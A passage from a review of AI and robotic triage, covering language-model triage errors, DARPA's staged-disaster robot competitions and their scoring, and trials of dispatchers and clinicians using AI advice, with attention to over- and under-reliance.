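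Certain words also led models to rate patients as more urgent than they were. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* examined real triage conversations in which the three best models all gave the same wrong answer. In 13 of the 26 cases of over-triage, the patient had a minor injury and had mentioned pain or bleeding, as almost everyone would after a bombing.

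### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the advice that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives the public. Their widely reported study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 60 vignettes, each varied in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department at once.

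ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 answers about four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack produced 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, it under-triaged nobody, so the combined rate is 17%. It recognised emergencies with a classic description but often missed those in which the patient was still fairly well but getting worse. Triage protocols tend to miss the same kind of casualty.

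Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same four vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six other 2026 models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original answer format and 50% when they answered in free text. Every free-text error was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the scorers had to classify as either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now". Free text had improved results in their earlier asthma test but worsened them here, so neither format gives the true under-triage rate.

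Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, offer a different explanation for the missed emergencies. They asked models separately for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, ranked the patients well by probability, with an area under the curve of at least 0.95. The failure lay partly in the cut-off. If a missed emergency is *R* times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the best policy is to refer a patient whenever

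probability of an emergency > 1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

If missing an emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral (*R* = 5), anyone with more than a 17% chance of having an emergency should go to hospital. ChatGPT Health behaved as if unnecessary referrals were worse than missed emergencies. Stating an *R* of 5 or 10 in the prompt made GPT-5-mini catch considerably more emergencies. Newer models did better without any such instruction. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital.

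The cut-off does not fully explain the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, because the service caught fewer than a cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service itself. They also used the same four emergency vignettes, so a score of 100% means only that a model handled two illnesses correctly.

For disaster triage, the most useful part of this work is that a commander could raise the cut-off in plain words as operating theatres fill. GPT-5.4 followed the stated values closely, while the Claude models moved in the right direction but by less than the prompt required. Even if a model followed the prompt perfectly, false alarms would be common. If 10% of casualties were truly urgent, a model that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest would be wrong in about half of its red tags. Yamin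 and colleagues tested one patient at a time, so nobody knows whether a model would apply the same cut-off to the sixtieth casualty as to the first.

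## Robots and drones tested in staged disasters, 2024 to 2026

A robot or drone can collect a casualty's signs itself, possibly before any medic arrives, whereas a language model needs someone to describe the casualty. The best-documented tests come from DARPA's Systems competition, the robot contest that ran alongside its Data competition. Its three events, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, used actors and manikins as casualties. The published results suggest that robots can find many casualties and read some of their signs, but they do not show whether medics with robots save more people than medics alone.

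### Examining someone from two metres away

No part of a team's system may touch a casualty. Under DARPA's 2026 rules, ground robots must stay at least two metres away, and drones at least one to ten metres, depending on their weight. Teams typically send drones to search the whole scene and ground robots to examine people more closely. Carnegie Mellon University's Team Chiron, for example, used two drones and three four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics.

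The robots combine several sensors:

- Finding people. A thermal camera can pick out a warm body in the dark. This matters on night courses because teams may not light the scene with visible light.
- Breathing. Radar or a camera picks up the rise and fall of the chest.
- Heart rate. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can extract the rhythm from video.
- Bleeding and wounds. Image-recognition software looks for blood, open wounds and missing limbs.
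- Alertness. The robot speaks to the casualty through a loudspeaker, and software judges whether they answer, move or open their eyes. A casualty gets two prompts.

All of these work best on a person who lies still in clear view. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, point out that a drone's movement can hide the small chest motion the software looks for. Drones also have short flight times and can carry little equipment. Ground robots get closer and carry better sensors, but they take time to cross the debris and reach each person.

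DARPA counts a heart rate as correct if it is within five beats a minute of the true rate over the preceding ten seconds. One miscounted beat in ten seconds changes the rate by six beats a minute, so software that counted beats would fail after a single mistake. The tolerance for breathing is three breaths a minute, which is reasonable for a sensor but can change a person's START category. A robot that reports 29 breaths a minute for someone who takes 32 is correct by DARPA's standard, but its reading could lead to a yellow tag instead of a red one.

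### Estimating the signs a robot cannot see

A robot rarely gets a clear reading of every sign, because the casualty may be lying face down or smoke may hide the chest. Chiron used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to estimate what the robot could not observe from what it could. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, built the network from interviews with three emergency medicine experts because they had no public data from mass casualty incidents to train on. They assigned probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 to links the experts described as strong, such as a lost leg causing severe bleeding, and 0.4 to 0.6 to moderate ones, such as a head injury affecting speech.

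The network gives a casualty with a head wound a 0.7 chance of having closed eyes. Suppose, to complete the example, that 30% of casualties have a head wound and that 20% of the others have closed eyes. If the robot sees closed eyes but cannot see the head, then

P(head wound | eyes closed) = (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 0.6

The probability of a head wound has doubled, and the network reports one although no camera has seen it.

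Chiron used the system at the 2024 event on two courses with 20 casualties in total. Each casualty had nine signs to report, making 180 possible findings in all.

| Sign | Sensors alone: answers given | Sensors alone: correct | With the network: answers given | With the network: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 12 | 6 | 19 | 12 |
| Respiratory distress | 6 | 5 | 19 | 16 |
| Head wound | 0 | 0 | 19 | 15 |
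| Torso wound | 0 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Arm injury | 14 | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Leg injury | 14 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Alertness (eyes, speech, movement) | 9 | 3 | 57 | 23 |
| All | 55 | 25 | 171 | 96 |

With the network, correct findings rose from 14% to 53% of the 180. This is the share of individual signs the system got right, which Rusiecki and colleagues call overall triage accuracy. It does not show how many casualties the system would have put in the right category.

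Most of the gain came from answering questions that the sensors had left blank. The 2024 rubric gave points for correct answers and took none away for wrong ones, so guessing could only raise the score. The sensors never produced a reading for head wounds, yet the network was right for 15 of 19 casualties. If most of them had no head wound, software that always answered "no wound" would have done about as well. For severe bleeding, the most important sign, the network was right for 12 of 19. There were only two possible answers, and random guessing would do at least that well 18% of the time.

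The counts also combine people who were bleeding with people who were not, so they cannot be used to calculate sensitivity for severe bleeding, which a medic would most want to know. A system that reported no bleeding for everyone could miss every dangerous case and still get 12 of 19 right.

The 2025 paper describes the network as treating a camera's label as certain, so if the camera wrongly reports no bleeding, no other evidence can correct it. The 2026 paper describes it as treating the label as uncertain evidence, which would let other evidence correct a mistake. Either way, the network is easy to carry into the field because it takes up less than 100 megabytes and gives an answer in under a millisecond on a Raspberry Pi 3, an old hobbyist computer. DARPA allows no internet connection during a run, which rules out any language model that a company runs on its own servers.

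The system missed one of the 20 casualties. The results also leave out Chiron's third run, a staged plane crash, because hardware failed before the robots set out.

### Scores in 2024 and 2025

The first event, in Perry, Georgia, had three courses that simulated a plane crash, a convoy ambush and a battlefield, according to *DTC Challenge 1*, a page by the University of Maryland's team, RoboScout. Six of the eleven teams scored zero on at least two courses in DARPA's results, so getting a system to work on the day was hard. DARPA averaged each team's best two runs, which hid some of the failures. The winner, DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, had an official score of 92.5 but averaged 82 over all three runs. DARPA already funded DART, so the team could not win money. DARPA instead paid $120,000 and $60,000 to two self-funded teams, Coordinated Robotics and UAS-DTU (DARPA,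 2024).

The 2025 event, at the same site, staged a C-130 transport plane crash and a night ambush, with smoke, darkness and casualties who walked about. DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists a maximum of 25 points per casualty, plus small bonuses for speed: 5 for the correct location on the map, 4 each for severe bleeding and respiratory distress, 1 each for heart and breathing rates, and up to 10 for injuries and alertness. Teams now lost points for wrong answers, including 2 for a mistake about bleeding. A robot that wrongly reported no severe bleeding in a woman who was bleeding to death would still score 19 if its other answers were correct, the same as if it had falsely reported severe bleeding in a man with bruises.

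The table gives the scores of the top six teams in 2025. The points system differed between the two years, so scores are comparable only within a year.

| Team | 2024: three runs | 2025: plane crash | 2025: night ambush | 2025: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 79, 61, 106 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 71, 37, 75 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 77, 52, 91 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
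| PRONTO | 0, 56, 0 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 13, 54, 27 | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 71, 53, 28 | 176 | 181 | 357 |

The ranking depended heavily on the scene. DART had by far the best score at the plane crash but came fourth at night, behind Coordinated Robotics, UAS-DTU and RoboScout. UAS-DTU scored about a fifth as much as DART at the crash but beat it by 86 points at night. A fire service that bought the overall winner might therefore get the weaker system for night work.

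The totals also cannot be turned into error rates, because DARPA's results tables give neither the number of casualties nor the highest possible score. *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, from the University of Maryland, reports that RoboScout won an award for finding the most casualties but also gives no number.

Josh Gaus, a drone engineer on RoboScout, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that people recognise unusual cases easily, while a robot will miss anything that was not in its training data. He recommends using robots for tasks that suit them, such as providing an overview from the air, and leaving others to people. Lindahl (2025) reports that Chiron's robots had to cope with uneven ground, low light and patchy communication.

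### Who decides the right answer

DARPA decides in advance which injuries each casualty has, and actors and manikins display them. Scorers check a team's reports against that plan, and check reported heart and breathing rates against measurements taken at the same time. Planning the injuries avoids a serious weakness of trauma registries, where the correct answer depends on what doctors happened to do.

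An actor with a painted thigh wound has a healthy person's circulation, without the pale skin and fast, weak pulse of someone who has lost two litres of blood. DARPA's contest can therefore test whether a camera reads a pulse correctly, but not whether a system recognises shock. DARPA measures heart rates in people at different levels of activity, which tests the sensor over a wider range of heart rates but doesn't reproduce the effects of injury.

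The scenario designers also have to choose signs that an actor can show, such as pooled blood or gasping, and DARPA's definition of an urgent casualty relies on the same signs. The test therefore includes almost no slow internal bleeding, which the older protocols also miss.

### Categories based on minutes

DARPA's first-pass categories, which depend on the minutes until a casualty needs treatment, match START's four colours only roughly.

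| DARPA category | Meaning | Nearest START colour |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, bleeding | Needs treatment within 5 minutes | Red |
| Urgent, airway | Needs treatment within 10 minutes | Red |
| Non-urgent, cannot walk | Expected to survive at least 25 minutes untreated | Yellow |
| Non-urgent, can walk | Expected to survive at least 25 minutes untreated | Green |
| Deceased | No breathing and no response | Black |

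For example, the unconscious but quietly breathing casualty described earlier is red under START but non-urgent in this contest. A person likely to die after about 15 minutes fits neither time limit, but under DARPA's list of signs, anyone who is alive and shows no sign of severe bleeding or respiratory distress is non-urgent. A robot can therefore score 100% in the contest and still disagree with START on many casualties.

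Separating bleeding from airway problems is more useful than a single red category because a medic then knows whether to bring a tourniquet. It also makes the test harder, since a robot gets no credit for recognising a dying casualty if it names the wrong cause.

DARPA uses another scale for evacuation. Priority 1 is for casualties who neither move nor speak, 2 for those whose movement and speech are both abnormal, 3 for alert people who cannot walk, and 4 for people who can walk and for the dead. The scale has no expectant category, so a casualty with a devastating head injury whom a SALT medic might tag grey is evacuated first. That makes sense if there are plenty of seats, but the rules set the same order however few there are.

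The alertness definitions also leave a gap. Someone who moans but does not move a limb has abnormal speech and absent movement. They do not count as unresponsive, because they make a sound, or as abnormal, because that requires both speech and movement to be abnormal. Under a literal reading of the rules, this person has normal alertness and gets priority 3, behind a confused man who is twitching, so a team that followed medical common sense would lose a point.

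### How DARPA scored rapid triage in 2026

DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* divides the finals into two parts. In the first, teams went through four separate tests, called gates: finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. In the second, robots worked with medics.

The rapid triage gate lasted five minutes. DARPA gave teams the casualties' positions so that the score would depend on triage alone. Each casualty got one label, which the team could not revise, and the score was

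score = 100 × Σ (*Y* − 0.5 × *Z*) ÷ (*C* × *T*), or 0 if this is negative

where *C* is the number of casualties and *T* the number of five-second steps in the run, here 60. At each step, *Y* is the number of casualties labelled correctly so far and *Z* the number labelled wrongly. The sum runs over all 60 steps, so an early correct label earns more than a late one.

Suppose there are ten casualties: two urgent, one dead, four who can walk and three who cannot. If a team submits all its labels after one minute, it can collect points during the remaining 48 of the 60 steps.

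| Labels submitted at one minute | Score |
|---|---|
| All ten correct | 80 |
| Nine correct, and a woman bleeding to death labelled as able to walk | 68 |
| Nine correct, and a man who can walk labelled as unable to | 68 |
| Nine correct, and one casualty not reported | 72 |
| Every casualty labelled as non-urgent, according to whether they are upright | 44 |

The mistakes in the second and third rows each lose a team 12 points, although one could kill someone and the other would probably do no harm. A team could also score 68 by labelling all ten casualties correctly but 35 seconds later. Anyone who sees only the score cannot tell a slow, accurate system from a fast one that missed half of the urgent casualties.

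A wrong label is penalized more than a missing one, so answering improves a robot's expected score only when its chance of being right is above one in three. This discourages blind guessing among five categories and is an improvement on 2024. But the same threshold applies to a bruise and a severed artery, although a medic would want to hear about a possible severe bleed even if the chance were only one in five.

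To win the prize for this gate, a team needed the highest score and had to label at least 60% of casualties correctly. The system in the last row, which checks only whether people are upright, labels seven of ten casualties correctly but misses both urgent ones. It would probably have lost to a better team, but it still meets the 60% requirement. Meeting that requirement is therefore no evidence of acceptable under-triage, and a separate minimum for urgent casualties would be needed to show that.

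The other three gates required teams to find 60% of casualties, assign 60% of evacuation priorities correctly, or get both the heart and breathing rates right for at least three people.

### Medics and robots in the same scene

The Army medics first worked alongside the robots at the 2025 event, in a separate demonstration with four of the teams. RoboScout's drones marked casualties on a map the medics could see on a phone, and its Spot robots called out and listened for replies. The University of Maryland calls the demonstration the first test of its kind.

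In 2026 this became the part of the contest that decided the main prize. Medics carried phones that showed each casualty's location, whether the system rated them urgent, and whether it had detected severe bleeding or respiratory distress. The drones went in early, and the medics and ground robots followed. Some simulated casualties would die at a set time unless a medic reached them.

The score out of 100 combined five measures, each between 0 and 1:

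score = 100 × (0.20 × treated + 0.25 × location + 0.25 × triage + 0.15 × evacuation + 0.15 × seats)

"Treated" is the share of casualties expected to die during the run whom a medic reached in time. "Location" and "triage" reward speed and accuracy much as the gates do. "Evacuation" is the share of evacuation priorities that were correct. "Seats" is the share of places on the first vehicles (4 to 12 of them) that the system gave to priority 1 casualties.

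Treated casualties, the measure closest to lives saved, therefore make up only 20% of the weighted score. Suppose ten people will die without treatment and two teams get these results.

| Measure | Team A | Points | Team B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2 of 10 | 4 | 9 of 10 | 18 |
| Location | 0.8 | 20 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Triage | 0.8 | 20 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Evacuation | 0.8 | 12 | 0.6 | 9 |
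| Seats | 8 of 10 | 12 | 6 of 10 | 9 |
| Total | | 68 | | 66 |

Team A wins even though seven more of its casualties died. Real results are unlikely to diverge this far, because medics who get good information quickly should reach more people in time. But they can if the phone display is confusing or the medics do not trust it, and a test of teamwork should detect those problems.

Teams also got 15 extra points if their robots navigated without human control for at least 60% of the run, as many points as they would get for treating three-quarters of the people who would otherwise die. Autonomy could matter at a real disaster, where few people may be free to steer robots, but the bonus doesn't measure whether the casualties were better off.

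Drones searched for the first ten minutes of the run, before medics could enter, and the casualties' condition did not change during that time. Medics often do arrive late at real scenes, so the drones' head start is realistic, but real casualties would get worse during the wait. DARPA's own definition of urgent bleeding allows five minutes before treatment, so some of the people the drones found early would be dead by the time a medic arrived.

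Neither the rules nor DARPA's finals page describes a run in which medics worked the same scene without machines. Without that comparison, even a high share of treated casualties doesn't show whether the machines helped. If medics with robots reach 70% of the dying in time, they might have reached 50% alone, or 75% if the phones had not distracted them. DARPA could have measured the difference by randomly assigning some medic crews to work comparable scenes without robots. Having the same crew work one scene twice would not be a fair test, because they would remember where people were.

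Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, describes a more modest aim in Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*. He wants to reproduce a medic's assessment in places that are too dangerous for medics or have too few of them to see everyone in the first ten minutes. The fair comparison there would be with casualties nobody assesses, so a robot that is often wrong could still be useful. The contest did not test that situation separately either.

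### The November 2026 final

The finals ran from 6 to 13 November at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. The four best teams from the gates could qualify for the runs with medics if their robots had navigated without human control for at least 60% of each of the first three gates. Each qualifying team had two runs by day and two by night, and DARPA added the scores of its best day run and best night run. The top two teams then met in a single championship run for prizes of $1.5 million and $500,000.

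Violante describes the scene as an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked about asking for help. RoboScout won with custom-built drones and three Spot robots.

Buildings and basements are hard for these systems. Only small drones, or larger ones with propeller guards, may go indoors. DARPA advised teams to have a drone land in place if it lost contact inside a building, and a drone that had landed on the course could not take off again during that run. A team that sent a drone into a basement where one person might be lying could therefore lose it for the rest of the run.

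DARPA's finals page still had no results on 23 November, ten days after the awards. RoboScout won with a higher combined score than the other finalist on one scene, and a single scene of 54 people, few of them urgent, gives only a rough idea of any error rate. The number of dying casualties RoboScout's medics reached in time and the number of urgent ones its robots labelled non-urgent would be far more informative than the ranking. DARPA must have both, because its scoring formula uses the first and its triage score comes from the labels that produce the second.

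## Triage AI in the hands of medical staff, 2018 to 2026

Researchers in ordinary emergency care have compared staff who have AI help with staff who do not, a comparison that DARPA's rules for the finals leave out. In one of the two best trials, staff with AI advice did slightly better than staff without it, and in the other they did no better. In both, staff with AI advice would have found more of the sickest patients if they had followed it more closely. Both trials took place in ambulance control rooms, where dispatchers, like medics at a disaster, decide who gets scarce help first.

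### Dispatchers with and without AI advice

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland where an ambulance came free while two or more patients were waiting. Nurses had judged these patients to be low priority over the phone. A model estimated each patient's risk from the interview answers and the nurses' typed notes. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. In the rest, the software calculated the scores but hid them.

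The reference standard was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a common measure of how ill someone is, calculated from the first vital signs the ambulance crew recorded. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied. Across 1,245 shortages, dispatchers were right 68.3% of the time with the AI and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers with the AI sent the first ambulance after a median of 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without it, though Spangler and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

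The gain in accuracy is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could make it non-significant. They had planned for 1,500 shortages but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. More cases ended up in the AI group than chance would explain, possibly because some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the software withheld its advice. The patients in the two groups were similar, so this probably had little effect on the result. The trial measured who got the first ambulance and did not test whether more patients survived.

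*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, it showed or withheld an alert to the dispatcher at random. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

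The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, so dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 arrests despite a correct warning on the screen. But 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts in that group (82%) were false. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have added only 2.7% to Copenhagen's emergency dispatches, which may be justified when minutes decide survival, but a disaster scene with four ambulances could not spare 28 runs for each extra arrest.

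### Prospective studies in emergency departments

The evidence from emergency departments is weaker. For *The effects of applying artificial intelligence to triage in the emergency department* (2024), Yi, Baik and Baek screened 1,633 studies and found only seven that were prospective and measured outcomes related to AI triage. The models' accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 99.1%. One neural network had a precision of 33% for the most urgent level, so about two-thirds of the patients it assigned to that level were less urgent.

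Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, reviewed six studies, mostly from single hospitals. Three of them come closest to practical use:

- In China, Liu and colleagues compared a machine-learning system with ordinary triage using data on 22,272 patients. Mis-triage was 0.9% with the system and 1.2% without it, or three fewer errors per 1,000 patients.
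- In Germany, Cotte and colleagues had 378 patients enter their symptoms in an app called Ada. It rated 8.9% of them as less urgent than hospital triage did, and its advice could have endangered 5.3%. Both figures are shares of all patients, not of the urgent ones.
- In South Korea, Cho and colleagues followed 19 nurses through 1,063 triage tasks with software that turned speech into records. Documentation was 19% faster than by hand, but the software was less accurate for fields with a fixed set of answers.

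The Korean weakness matters for disasters because a triage protocol's inputs are mostly fixed answers, such as whether a casualty can walk. The Chinese error rates also need careful interpretation. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026), the study protocol for research in Basel, cites mis-triage rates of 15% to 33% from other research, so a rate near 1% must reflect a much narrower definition of error or a much larger denominator.

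The most dramatic results come from a busy public hospital in Istanbul. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) allocated 18,000 adults equally to triage by Infermedica, a commercial AI system, or by one of two established hospital scales, the ESI and the Manchester Triage System.

| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
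| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor risk" group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Reported triage errors | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |

After adjustment for age, vital signs and other factors, the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester. The study has too many problems to support this result, which would otherwise be the best evidence that AI triage saves lives. Boğa used the same rules to assign all patients to risk groups, based on vital signs on arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. One group had twice as many poor-risk patients as the other, which random allocation of 6,000 patients to each system could not plausibly produce, so either the groups differed from the start or the triage method influenced the classification. The error rates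 are also impossible as stated, because reviewers checked 300 charts per system and 0.93% of 300 is 2.8 patients. Boğa calls the study both randomised and observational, and cautions that it cannot establish cause.

Boğa also excluded patients in the "red zone", who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ChatGPT on 138 people in Riyadh that excluded patients who needed immediate resuscitation. The Swedish trial took only low-priority cases. These choices protect patients from an unproven tool, but they also mean that none of the three studies measures under-triage among the people it is most important for a disaster tool to find.

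Two reviews from 2026 go further and report no prospective studies at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included 14 studies, and *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* (Bala, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) included eight. Both searched periods that cover the German study, so they missed or excluded at least one prospective study. Their broader complaint is still fair, since only one of the 14 studies in the first review showed a direct improvement in care, which was fewer missed heart tracings.

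Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults and found an area under the curve of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration. They modelled that AI might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Such projections hold only if staff act on the warnings, and in Copenhagen AI warnings barely changed what dispatchers did.

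### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the broader tendency to defer to a machine. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a medic makes an error of omission by walking past a bleeding woman because her icon on the phone is not red.

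The cleanest way to measure how much a medic relies on triage AI is to record the medic's own answer for each of, say, 100 casualties, show them the AI's answer, and then record their final answer.

| Medic's first tag | AI's tag | Casualties | Final tag right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 |

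In the 13 cases where only the medic was right at first, the medic switched to a wrong answer in 4, an over-reliance rate of 31%. In the 20 cases where only the AI was right, the medic kept the wrong answer in 10, an under-reliance rate of 50%. Alone, the medic would have been right 73 times and the AI 80 times. Together they were right 79 times, so a study comparing only medics with and without AI would show a gain but not that the AI alone did slightly better. A medic who always knew when to trust the AI would have been right 93 times.

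In real experiments, wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

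With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion. Human review therefore made the results worse in the first group and hardly better in the second. The readers were looking at still images rather than injured people, and an AI that is wrong 30% of the time is a harsh test. But they were also specialists doing their normal work, without a crowd of casualties waiting.

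The Swedish trial provides a rare measurement of human review in real emergency work. Dispatchers followed the tool in 80.9% of the shortages in which they saw its choice. Spangler and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time, instead of 68.3%, if they had always followed it. Dispatchers overrode the tool in about 126 shortages, for a net loss of about 26 correct decisions. Judged by NEWS, human review therefore removed some of the tool's benefit, but some dispatchers may have had good reasons that NEWS does not capture, such as severe pain in a patient with normal vital signs.

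The tool marked high-confidence choices in red and low-confidence choices in orange. It was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases. Dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both, at 81.7% and 80.3%. The confidence signal had no detectable effect on their behaviour, although such a signal would be an obvious way to direct a busy medic's attention to doubtful cases.

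Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. According to *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led users to think longer when they disagreed with a model, which may reduce over-reliance. But the same paper cites evidence that explanations can make a wrong answer look rigorous and leave users less likely to spot a serious error. At a disaster, the extra thinking time would also delay the next casualty's assessment.

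Another option is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment designed to test this with 150 laypeople in Spain, who judged whether defendants were guilty with help from a system that made mistakes. A medic could similarly tag a casualty before the phone displays the AI's tag. That would preserve the medic's independent judgement but lose most of the speed the AI was meant to add.

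Human review also adds little when the reviewer has no information beyond what the model has, or has it but doesn't use it. In a two-month study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, more than 500 nurses and a model each predicted which patients would need admission. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy across nearly 50,000 visits. However, predicting admission is different from judging urgency, and a medic at a scene can see things that a vital-signs model cannot, such as an abdominal wound.

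Whether medics at a disaster would trust AI too much or too little probably depends on the tag. The hypothetical tool from the first section gave 40 urgent tags, of which 25 were wrong, and left 60 people untagged, of whom only five were urgent. A medic using it would learn that its urgent tags are usually wrong and that untagged people are rarely urgent. If medics respond as the dispatchers in Copenhagen and the radiologists seem to have done, they will start to discount the urgent tags and stop checking untagged people, including the five the tool missed. A test of human review therefore needs to count how many of the AI's under-triage errors the medics correct, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the easy cases.

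### What carries over to a disaster

The Swedish result applies best to disasters because the dispatchers had to decide which of several waiting people got the next ambulance, which is the central choice in a disaster. The finding that staff ignore correct advice and confidence signals probably applies too, though how strongly is unknown. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that high workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely, so medics at a scene may accept more wrong advice than the trials suggest.

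The staffing in these studies is harder to reproduce in a disaster. Swedish dispatchers could confer with the nurses who had spoken to the patients. In Istanbul, nurses had 24 hours of training over three days and a supervisor on every shift. Ambulance crews may use a disaster tool once in a career, and the police and fire crews who tested Ten Second Triage had half an hour's training. Hospital staff also see each patient again later, so they have a chance to correct a bad triage decision.

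Hospital and disaster triage also differ in time per patient. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study of nurses in China, reports that hospital triage nurses have three to five minutes. START allows less than one. Typing in a patient's age, sex and symptoms might fit within hospital triage but take longer than the whole START assessment. The shorter wait reported in Istanbul would also help little at a scene where triage is fast and surgeons are scarce.

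The Copenhagen software handled only 74.7% of the calls it was meant to process because of downtime, even though it ran in a city dispatch centre with a permanent connection. The Swedish model ran on a server that the dispatch software contacted for each comparison. After an earthquake, a tool that depends on a server might give no advice, and crews who had come to rely on it would have to use a protocol they had stopped practising.

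Casualties who cannot answer questions pose the hardest problem. Of the Swedish model's 2,367 variables, 2,293 recorded words in the notes or answers to interview questions. Infermedica needs at least one clearly described symptom, and the Copenhagen software needs a caller who can talk. An unconscious stranger under rubble can provide none of this, and many of the people in most danger cannot speak. Hospital tools of this kind would work best on the walking wounded, whom START already sorts in seconds.

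### Headsets and delegation

Some researchers are building tests that more closely resemble a disaster. Nelson and colleagues designed two exercises for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on the wearer's view. In the smaller one, a responder has ten minutes to triage five virtual patients, one from each SALT category. The responder can hear a patient's heartbeat by placing two fingers on the wrist, and count breaths by leaning towards the chest. In the larger one, two responders have ten minutes to triage 20 actors at a staged fertiliser explosion in a derelict building, or about one minute of a responder's time per casualty. A facilitator follows each responder and reads out vital signs that a healthy actor cannot fake.

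Nelson and colleagues describe the design but give no results, so the exercises do not yet show whether a headset helps. But they could measure reliance on the AI well, because the software records where responders look, what they touch and how long they spend on each casualty. A researcher could display a wrong tag for a few of the 20 actors and see whether responders examined those people before accepting the tag. Gaze data would also distinguish a medic who checked and agreed with the AI from one who never looked.

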